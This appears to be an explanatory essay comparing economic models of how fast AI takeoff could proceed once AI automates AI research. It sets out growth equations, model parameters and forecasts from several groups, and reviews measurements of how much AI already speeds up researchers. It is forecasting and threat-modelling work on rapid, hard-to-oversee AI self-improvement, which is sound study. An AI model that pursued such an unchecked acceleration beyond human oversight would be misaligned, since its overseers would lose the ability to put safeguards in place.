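# Observations that could tell fast from slow models of AI takeoff

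## What do takeoff models calculate, and what makes a takeoff fast or slow?

AI takeoff is the period from full automation of coding or of AI research to AI far beyond the best humans. A takeoff is fast if it lasts about a year or less, and slow if it lasts several years or more. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which concern when AI takes over the research. Someone can expect automation in 2028 and a slow takeoff, or automation in 2045 and a takeoff of a few months, without contradiction.

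The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Economists and AI forecasters have recently turned that argument into quantitative models. Most of these models share a small core from the economics of innovation, consisting of an equation for how fast AI software improves and an assumption about what happens to that equation once AI systems do the research. Whether the calculated takeoff lasts months or many years depends largely on a few numbers in that core.

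### Compute, software and research effort

Software efficiency, written S, is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, the computation used to train an AI model. It depends on the architecture, the training algorithm, the data and much else. Researchers usually measure its growth by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. By this measure, S has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

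Effective compute is training compute multiplied by S. If a company triples its training compute and doubles its software efficiency, its effective compute grows sixfold, and the models treat its next AI as if it were trained with six times the compute and the old software. This simplification may be wrong, since some algorithms may help only at large scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the term differently, to mean the computing power that runs AI researchers multiplied by its efficiency, excluding training compute.

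Takeoff models concentrate on S because software can change quickly. A company can use a better AI for further research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Many models therefore hold hardware constant, or increase it on a preset schedule, and calculate how S changes over time.

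Research effort, R, raises S. R combines human researchers, AI labor and experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test ideas rather than to train the final model or serve users. Economists measure how strongly one quantity depends on another with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input. If Y = X^0.6, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is 0.6, and doubling X raises Y by about 52 percent.

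### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model of innovation in 1995. For AI software it reads:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

The left side is the rate of change of software efficiency. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, R × S^(−β), which is easier to think about. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of constant size would improve software by the same percentage every year. With the same effort, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29 percent at β = 0.5 and by half at β = 1. Nobody knows the right value well. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lets β range from 0.3 to 1, and Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses.

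As long as the researchers are human, steady progress requires ever more effort. If R grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of S settles at 1/β times the growth rate of R. With β = 0.5, if research effort doubles every year, software efficiency eventually doubles twice a year. The ratio 1/β is the return to research, which is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one percent. Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the progress, but the long-run pace depends on growth in the supply of researchers, which is set outside the model.

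### When AI does the research

Suppose AI does all the research on a constant stock of chips, so that research effort R depends on software efficiency S. If efficiency in running AI improves along with efficiency in training it, doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who may also be better. But extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and their experiments compete for the same compute. The models represent the combined effect with an exponent λ, the elasticity of research effort with respect to software efficiency, so R is proportional to S^λ. Substituting this into the growth equation makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λ−β).

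So progress accelerates if λ exceeds β and slows if λ is below β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of S raises the growth rate by about 7 percent, because 2^0.1 is about 1.07. If β is 0.75 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 10 percent.

These differences compound with each doubling. If the first doubling takes three months in both cases, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, take 22 months at β = 0.5 and 50 months at β = 0.75. Both values of β are well inside Kwa's range. At β = 0.5, the doubling times also shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 45 months. No real process could do that, so the equation must stop holding before then.

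*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example that needs no algebra. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the hardware can hold twice as many researchers each time efficiency doubles. If the first doubling takes 2 papers, the next 6 and the one after that 18, then 1, 2 and 4 researchers complete them in 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, it takes 1.5 months, and later doublings are faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. In the notation above, λ is 1 in both cases, while β is about 1.6 when progress slows and 0.6 when it accelerates.

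Papers that set λ to 1 usually write the return to research as r and state the condition as r > 1, which is the same test. Papers use the Greek letters less consistently. Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli, for example, both use λ for how much parallel research efforts duplicate each other.

### Full automation, acceleration and explosion

The explosion may not follow, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Full automation may enormously increase the amount of research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Progress would then jump, but only once, and ideas would keep getting harder to find afterwards. If β exceeds λ,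 progress is fastest just after the jump and then slows.

Acceleration also doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over the last research tasks, but progress can still accelerate for as long as the model holds if two things happen quickly enough. First, the share of tasks that only humans can do must keep shrinking, so that a fixed number of people can concentrate on a smaller and smaller part of the work. Otherwise, the human tasks limit progress. Second, the AI labor that a given stock of chips supplies must keep growing. Otherwise, automating more tasks spreads the same computing power more thinly.

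Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do all of AI research without human researchers. Companies might still employ people after that point, out of habit or because the law requires it. Self-sustaining acceleration is a separate condition, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labor, compute or other outside inputs. It occurs when λ > β.

"Intelligence explosion" has no agreed meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is what any self-sustaining acceleration leads to in the simple equation with constant exponents. Chan and colleagues use it more loosely, for an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. A large enough jump at full automation would meet their definition even if progress slowed afterwards.

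The length of a takeoff depends on more than the sign of λ−β. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* separates the initial speed-up at full automation, the acceleration or deceleration that follows, and the distance left before software reaches its fundamental limits. If progress starts fast, software can improve a lot even as progress slows. In one of Forethought's examples, r is only 0.7 and software doubles in the first month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

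Growth in outside inputs also affects takeoff speed. If additional chips raise research effort at a steady rate n, on top of the feedback from software, and β is greater than λ, the growth rate of S tends towards n/(β−λ). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, that is almost seven times n, compared with 1.3 times n without feedback. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still multiply the effect of new hardware several times, and a model that holds hardware constant will not show this.

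### How an acceleration can end

So far, λ and β have been held constant for mathematical convenience. If λ starts at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the acceleration lasts only until λ falls below 0.5 or β rises above 0.6.

Uneven progress could make an acceleration temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that improves one part of the training process but not another. Suppose each part uses 50 of every 100 units of compute. If AI cuts one part's compute use by a factor of ten, the total falls to 55. A hundredfold cut brings it to 50.5, and no improvement to that part alone can bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI starts to improve the other part too. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50 percent of the chips' capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

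Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up research as a whole. In METR's model, which allows no substitution between tasks, automating a share f of research tasks speeds up research labor by at most 1/(1−f). The limit is twofold at 50 percent automation, tenfold at 90 percent and a hundredfold at 99 percent. If automation stays at 90 percent, the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold, however good AI becomes at the automated tasks.

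Experiment compute may run short once labor is abundant, and so may high-quality data. Training runs also take time, currently three months or more in some cases according to Chan and colleagues, though developers could shorten them or improve an existing model without retraining it. Software must eventually approach physical limits, where further research yields nothing. An acceleration could still go through many doublings before any of these constraints stops it, and the models disagree about how many.

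An acceleration could also continue without becoming a takeoff. AI might get steadily better at optimizing AI software, where a program can easily check each result, but improve much more slowly at work that is harder to verify. S would then accelerate while the abilities that matter elsewhere lagged behind.

### Where a takeoff starts and finishes

To calculate how long a takeoff lasts, a model must define when it starts and ends. The most detailed definitions come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also published the scenario *AI 2027*.

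An automated coder is an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, it must work alone on 5 percent of the company's compute and be as productive as the human coders would be without any AI. A superhuman AI researcher must meet that standard and also match the company's best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. It gets 1 percent of the compute for this. Full automation is defined as the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher. The model limits compute because an AI that needed all of it to replace the staff would leave none for experiments.

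Superintelligence is the last milestone. It requires an AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its translation from research skill into general ability is very rough, so its estimates for this milestone are much less reliable than those for the other two.

The length of a takeoff depends on where the count starts. Counting from the automated coder includes the time AI needs to acquire superhuman research taste, which is left out when counting from the superhuman AI researcher. Two forecasts of "two years" can therefore cover quite different amounts of AI progress.

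### Why evidence from before full automation matters

A takeoff in progress would reveal a good deal about λ and β, but possibly too late for anyone to act on it. In one of Forethought's accelerating examples, each doubling of software takes 63 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, so software improves 32-fold in about ten weeks. Forethought warns that by the time clear signs appear, it may be too late to put safeguards in place. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance because progress at such speeds would be too fast for normal policymaking. They add that only the companies automating their research have much of the relevant data.

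The record of software progress under human research gives some early evidence about β, because the difficulty of finding ideas affects human researchers too, though compute was also growing throughout that record. There is much less evidence about λ. Kwa doubts that anyone can test his model on data from before 2026, because AI automated so little of the research before 2025.

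## Which quantities do the models predict differently before full automation?

A single model can produce both fast and slow takeoffs, so the models don't divide neatly into a fast camp and a slow camp with distinct predictions for the next couple of years. In some simulations of the AI Futures Model, takeoff lasts a few months. In others, the acceleration fades until more chips arrive. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, published probabilities for how long the step from automated coder to superintelligence would take. With his inputs, the model gave a 26 percent chance of less than one year and a 43 percent chance of less than three. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent to account for factors the model omits, mainly the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

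So one set of equations and one person's inputs can produce both fast and slow takeoffs, depending on the values of a few parameters. Some of those values should have observable effects before full automation. Identifying which ones requires knowing how each model links better AI to faster research.

### Better coding, then better judgment

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published with the scenario *AI 2027*, needs almost no equations. It lists four milestones, estimates how long human researchers alone would take to get from each to the next, and then shortens those times by the amount AI speeds up the work. It holds training compute constant and assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The superhuman coder is a stricter milestone than the automated coder. The AI must complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and the company must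 be able to use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5-fold | 4 years, with a 15 percent chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25-fold | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250-fold | 95 years |
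| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000-fold | |

The 19 years of work in the second row would take nine months at a steady 25-fold speed-up. But the speed-up rises to 250-fold during that work, and if it rises exponentially, the work takes only about three and a half months. The next 95 years of work take two months. The forecast is fast because the speed-up grows more quickly than the work gets harder, and both of these are the forecasters' estimates. The 80 percent interval for the 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

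Only the 5-fold figure in the table applies before full automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that writing code becomes about 100 times faster, but researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. They therefore estimate the gains from smaller experiments, fewer bugs and better use of idle chips, and get a little under 6-fold, which they round down to 5. The same kind of itemized estimate gave 417-fold for the superhuman AI researcher. They found that too high and relied instead on two survey-based methods, which gave 26-fold and 24-fold. Their rejection of the 417-fold estimate is a reason not to put much trust in the 5-fold figure either.

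The AI Futures Model replaced these guessed speed-ups with equations. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The model then combines human and AI coders into total coding labor, with strongly diminishing returns, so quadrupling the number of coders working in parallel helps about as much as doubling their speed. Coding labor and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company runs. Multiplying that number by research taste gives research effort, the R of the growth equation.

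Better research taste can make the later stages fast. Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the supply of chips limits experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In Lifland's original inputs, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile learns 3.7 times as much from the same experiments as the median researcher. The model assumes that AI taste improves along this human scale as effective compute grows, and continues past the top of it. Ignoring the model's upper limit on taste, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have roughly 45 times the median taste, which is too far beyond the human range to check against data about humans.

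Whether taste can sustain an acceleration by itself depends on whether λ exceeds β in the growth equation. At Lifland's median values, taste alone gives a λ of about 0.25, against a β of about 0.32, so progress slows, and each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling takes roughly 30 percent less time than the one before. But the doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations, and many of the others still reach superintelligence because the company keeps adding chips. The median simulation reaches superintelligence about five years after the automated coder.

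AI Futures revised the model in August 2026. The model now simulates the leading AI's training run, because a better algorithm improves capabilities only after someone trains a model with it. This change makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The revision also added two ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on the growth of coding uplift and the other on the growth of revenue. It kept the original method, which extrapolates METR's time horizons.

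### More AI labor on the same chips

Forethought's two papers hold the stock of chips constant. Eth and Davidson asked in the first whether progress would accelerate, and Davidson and Houlden simulated its course in the second. Their simulation starts when AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. The model has no separate variable for research taste, and it treats any improvement in AI's research ability as additional researchers of the old quality.

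Davidson and Houlden sample the initial speed-up in software progress from a range of 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8, and the return to research, r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits, and that r falls steadily along the way. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, happens within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that ten years of progress does.

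At the median values, most of this progress comes from the initial jump in speed rather than from later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software now doubles every three months, so an 8-fold jump cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. The doubling time then shrinks to just under 10 days over the first eight doublings and lengthens after that. The first year has about 26 doublings, compared with 32 if the doubling time had stayed at 11 days. The feedback that gets most of the attention in debates about takeoff therefore slightly reduces the year's total.

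The size of the jump depends on how much extra labor helps when experiment compute stays the same, so researchers should measure that. They can study it today with human labor and small amounts of AI labor.

Forethought roughly converts the median forecast in *AI 2027* to ten years of progress in 13 months. Forethought's own model gives about a 20 percent chance of faster progress than that, so the two groups disagree much more about the typical pace than about what pace is possible.

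### Tasks, money and the wider economy

Tom Davidson's earlier and broader compute-centric model, from 2023, divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AI takes over one after another as effective compute grows. The main parameter is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks and one that can do all of them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a thousandfold gap would take three years to cross and a hundred-thousandfold gap would take five. In the model, both times are shorter because AI already speeds up research while the gap is closing.

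Unlike Forethought's simulation, this model has automation rising over a long period before full automation, when people can observe it. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI, meaning AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson did not design the main model for the period after full automation, but Kokotajlo and Lifland report that for that period he gave a 65 percent chance of an acceleration from software alone, which would typically multiply effective compute by 100 to 1,000.

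*GATE* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, extends this approach to the whole economy. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI automate a growing share of all labor. This raises output, part of which funds more chips and research. Building chip factories and data centers quickly costs extra, which slows the cycle. Software research in *GATE* depends on how much the economy spends on it, whereas in Davidson's model better software also speeds up research directly, even without more spending. Kokotajlo and Lifland find that *GATE* gives a less aggressive takeoff as a result, though with somewhat earlier automation. They also object to its default limit on software efficiency, which is 10,000 times today's level, or about 13 doublings. Davidson's default allows about 40.

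*GATE* gives the most detailed predictions about investment, but they are hard to test against real spending. The model calculates what a planner with perfect foresight would invest to maximize people's welfare over time. Real investors are uncertain about AI, and they cannot capture all the benefits of research that others will copy. If companies spend less than the planner would, AI might be less productive than the model assumes, or investors might just be unsure. Epoch AI included optional settings for both frictions, so the same spending figures can fit several versions of the model.

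The economic approach rests on an argument about which work AI will automate first. Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's value would come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They thought AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that AI may automate it only after much other work. They also expected r to be near or below 1 once the need for experiments and data is counted. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies have strong incentives to automate their own research first, that they have the data to do it, and that coding has so far been among the easiest jobs to automate. The order in which AI automates jobs can be observed before full automation, but it would not settle the value of r.

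Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the two feedback loops. Progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive (the growth rate keeps rising) if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither does alone. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth goes to infinity within six years. That figure doesn't translate directly into a time to superintelligence, but the result suggests that an analysis of software alone can find a slowdown where the economy as a whole would accelerate.

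### The rival predictions

The table compares what the models imply for five quantities that people could measure before full automation. "Explicit" means the model contains or calculates the quantity. "Implied" means one can work out at least a direction from the model's structure. "None" means the model is compatible with any measurement.

| Quantity | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI Futures | Davidson (2023) | *GATE* | Forethought | Davidson and colleagues |
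|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early uplift | Explicit: algorithmic progress 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder | Explicit: coding uplift grows roughly exponentially | Implied: rises with the share of research tasks AI can do | Implied: AI raises output, which funds research | Explicit in one variant: software progress starts 10 percent faster | Implied: rises with automation |
| Labor in place of experiment compute | Implied: coding 100 times as fast gives only 5-fold progress | Explicit: elasticity of substitution about 0.87 | Implied: research needs both | None: money buys research as a whole | Explicit: elasticity of substitution 1 | Implied: bottlenecks lose out to fast enough automation |
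| Rate of improvement in taste | Implied: AI matches the best human by July 2027 | Explicit: rises with effective compute | None | None | Implied: counts as extra researchers | None |
| Algorithmic progress at fixed compute | Explicit: speeds up with each milestone | Explicit: rises with coding labor and taste | Explicit: rises with automation | Explicit: depends on research spending | Explicit: doubles every three months, then jumps | Implied: accelerates if the feedback is strong enough |
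| Investment and output | None | Implied: revenue helps date the automated coder | Explicit: spending on compute grows | Explicit: both follow from the planner's choices | None | Explicit: output finances research |

Some predictions in the same row of the table count as explicit but don't conflict, because the models measure different things. This problem is worst for uplift. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the term for the speed-up of algorithmic progress as a whole. The August revision of the AI Futures Model uses the speed-up of coding, and METR's simplified version of that model uses the speed-up of research labor. A company could truthfully report that its coding is many times faster but its algorithmic progress has barely sped up.

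The models' predictions of how quickly uplift grows can be compared. AI Futures describes a simplified calculation in which coding uplift minus one, the excess speed due to AI, grows exponentially. In Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate, coding is now twice as fast as it would be without AI, the excess doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to coding 20 times as fast. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

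METR's model contains the same curve. The share of research tasks that AI can do is an S-shaped function of effective compute, and people do the rest. The amount by which the speed-up of research labor exceeds one is then proportional to a power of effective compute, so it also grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold. Within his range for how quickly automation follows capability, this excess doubles every 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, the same four or so doublings would take five years. Kokotajlo's figure is at the fast end of this range, although he estimates the speed-up of coding and Kwa that of all research labor, which should speed up more slowly. Two good measurements of uplift a year apart would narrow the range considerably.

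Estimates differ on how much research would slow if a company kept all its researchers but lost nine tenths of its experiment compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess, partly from informal surveys, that research would continue at 40 percent of its old speed. The median parameters in Forethought's main equation imply 50 percent, and METR's ranges imply between 13 and 30 percent. A company could test these estimates on some of its own teams without waiting for better AI.

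The opposite extreme, in which labor becomes nearly free, is harder to test. METR and Forethought use a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, so enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. The AI Futures Model puts the elasticity at about 0.87. When the elasticity is below 1, even unlimited coding labor can speed up research only by a finite factor, which the model's developers place anywhere between 2 and about 200. But elasticities of 0.87 and 1 produce nearly the same results over the modest changes in labor and compute that companies see before full automation.

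Algorithmic progress is also difficult to compare because the models measure it in different units. This explains part of the gap between Forethought's software, which doubles every three months (16-fold a year), and METR's software efficiency, which grows 5-fold a year. Forethought estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every six months, then argues that a gain in training efficiency is worth about twice as much to research as the same gain in the number of AI copies. So a measurement of falling compute requirements can't contradict either figure without an assumption about the value of better capabilities.

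This conversion accounts for much of the spread in r. Forethought's median is 1.2, while Kokotajlo and Lifland derive about 4 from their own median forecast. (AI Futures later put the values in the *AI 2027* model at between 1.6 and 2.8.) The corresponding ratio in the AI Futures Model, counting taste alone at Lifland's original medians, is about 0.8. Most of the data behind Forethought's estimate concern falling compute requirements. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses the more important gains, where new algorithms achieve results that old ones couldn't with any realistic amount of compute. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Forethought doubles its estimate of r to allow for such gains, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that too little. Their point about new capabilities seems right, but it isn't enough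 to determine whether the correct factor is two or ten.

### Which parameters move takeoff, and which move its start

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and people often argue about the ones least related to takeoff. One of these determines whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR found that changing this parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 also lengthened the simulated takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four, which looks like strong evidence that time horizons matter for takeoff too.

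One of the model's developers checked where that effect came from. He set the parameter to 0.99, which put the automated coder in January 2040 and superintelligence four years and two months later. Then he returned it to its old value and instead made time horizons double more slowly, which put the automated coder in December 2039, and takeoff again lasted four years and two months. Takeoff was longer mainly because it started later, and compute in the model grows more slowly by 2040. A trend in time horizons can therefore be good evidence of when takeoff begins, but by itself it is very weak evidence of how long takeoff lasts.

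The length of takeoff is most sensitive to how quickly AI taste improves with effective compute. It also depends on how much taste differs between human researchers, how good the automated coder's taste already is, and how much research suffers with less experiment compute. In August 2026, after seeing early results of a test of research taste, Lifland raised his median for the speed at which taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, in the model's units, and the advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7-fold to 4-fold. If nothing else changes, these revisions raise the λ due to taste alone from about 0.25 to 0.29, still below the β of 0.32. Kokotajlo, another of the model's developers, estimates the speed of improvement at 3, which would raise λ to about 0.38 and turn the slowdown into an acceleration.

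METR's simplification cuts the 33 parameters to 8 and leaves out taste as a separate skill. Its median date for 99 percent automation is 2032. That date depends most on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and on how quickly greater capability turns into automation. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, moves the date to 2034. The second parameter alone would move it beyond 2036 only if software had to become more than 37 times as efficient to get from 50 to 73 percent of tasks automated. Kwa considers his model a forecast of when automation arrives, not of takeoff, because superhuman taste could make progress after automation much faster.

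The labor share, which is the weight of labor relative to compute in producing research, hardly affects METR's dates, because both inputs grow so quickly before full automation that their relative weight makes little difference. After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, it has a large effect. In Forethought's equations, halving the labor share from 0.5 to 0.25 halves r from 1.2 to 0.6, which turns an initial acceleration into a slowdown. It also shrinks the initial jump from 15-fold to about 4-fold, according to a simple formula that Forethought uses as one of its guides. A forecaster who tunes a model to predict the right automation date could therefore get the labor share badly wrong without noticing.

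β is different because it acts in both periods. A higher β delays automation and also weakens the acceleration afterwards, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find quickly should move a forecaster towards later and slower at once. The initial jump in Forethought's model affects only what comes afterwards, and in a very simple way, since doubling the jump makes the whole process run twice as fast. A more distant limit on software mostly lets the acceleration continue for longer.

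The sensitivity analyses don't quite agree on how much training time matters. Forethought tested a version in which companies must retrain their AI from scratch and spend part of each software improvement on shortening training runs. Its main probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points. AI Futures found that simulating the training run slowed takeoff, particularly in the fastest cases. This difference is hard to interpret because the models differ in many other ways. Forethought's results cover software progress over a year, and a delay before new algorithms reach a trained model may matter less to that than to a forecast of when superintelligence arrives.

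The date of automation may still be indirect evidence about takeoff speed. In the AI Futures Model, 17 percent of all simulations accelerate at least as sharply as the median of *AI 2027*, compared with 35 percent of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Early automation and fast takeoff are correlated in the model partly because some parameters make AI more useful to research both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, and partly because the developers assumed that fast progress in coding goes with fast progress in research taste. Kokotajlo is not sure the correlation is real. He suggests that if automation comes late, takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would by then have accumulated vast amounts of compute to run the first AI that can do the research.

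## How much does AI already speed up AI researchers?

Estimates of how much AI sped up technical work in late 2025 and the first half of 2026 range from 4 percent to 13-fold. Some of this spread is measurement error, but much of it comes from people using "uplift" for four different quantities.

Speed on a task is how much faster someone finishes a single task with AI than without it. Coding uplift is the speed-up across all of a person's or company's coding. Uplift of research labor also covers the rest of a researcher's work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Uplift of overall algorithmic progress is the factor by which AI multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency, which depends on experiment compute as well as labor.

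For example, suppose AI writes a plotting script 20 times as fast as a researcher would, but makes her coding as a whole only 4 times as fast. If coding used to take half her time and nothing else gets faster, her research output might double. If labor has a weight of 40 percent in producing research and compute has the rest, the company's algorithms improve about 1.3 times as fast. The growth equation uses this last speedup, but nearly all published measurements are of the other three kinds.

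### Trials with and without AI

METR's first randomized trial used data from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly selected which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest. Still, the gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is a good reason to be careful with surveys.

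METR (2026) started a follow-up trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18 percent less time (1.22 times as fast) and the new ones took 4 percent less (1.04 times as fast), which matches the range of 1.04 to 1.2 that the AI Futures Project cites. Neither result clearly differs from zero, since the confidence interval runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the original developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

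METR considers these data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. In a METR survey, 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

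Suppose AI cuts the time for four fifths of a developer's work by 4 percent, and for the remaining fifth by 90 percent. If the developer submits only the first kind of work, the trial measures work going 1.04 times as fast, but the whole workload, with the same mix of tasks as before, would go 1.27 times as fast. Because of such omissions, METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound. It thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the people missing from the data are the most active users of AI.

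By contrast, measurements of work that people chose to do with AI overstate the speedup. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold on work that seven METR technical staff did with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. METR calls these figures a soft upper bound and expects the true productivity gain to be substantially lower, since someone who does certain tasks 10 times as fast probably doesn't create 10 times as much value.

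Epoch AI looked for a similar effect among 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's publicly developed coding agent. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each accepted code change, and Epoch AI added up the hours for each contributor and day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours, more than an engineer could work in a day, on 8 percent of contributor-days. The share had been 2 percent a year earlier, based on only 101 contributor-days, and about 1 percent in the second half of 2025. The three models ranked the changes by size similarly, but for the typical change their highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler.

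### What researchers and engineers report

A survey can cover a person's whole job, including the parts that no trial does. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median answers to three differently worded questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI.

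METR had expected the gap, because people with access to AI take on tasks that it has made quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard might have taken days without AI, so it adds a lot to measured speed, but it may do little for the project. Value is closer to what a takeoff model needs, although respondents find it harder to judge. METR designed two of the value questions to be nearly equivalent, but respondents' answers to them differed noticeably.

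Some checks suggest that the answers are too high. METR's employees, who know about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

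Anthropic's surveys of its staff give higher numbers and faster growth. AI Futures takes them to mean that coding uplift rose from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months. The 4-fold figure comes from a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median estimate among 130 members of the research teams was that they produced about 4 times as much with the new model Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Since the question was about output on projects they would have worked on anyway, the answer may be closer to uplift of research labor than to coding uplift. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

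The small samples make the trend hard to trust. According to METR, Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own evidence that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also objects that the risk report overlooks how much AI research could accelerate before full automation.

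### Counts of code and of work led by AI

Records of a company's output avoid the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. (Elsewhere in the same document the baseline is 2021 to 2025, but output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024.) Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the increase came in 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the merged code in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

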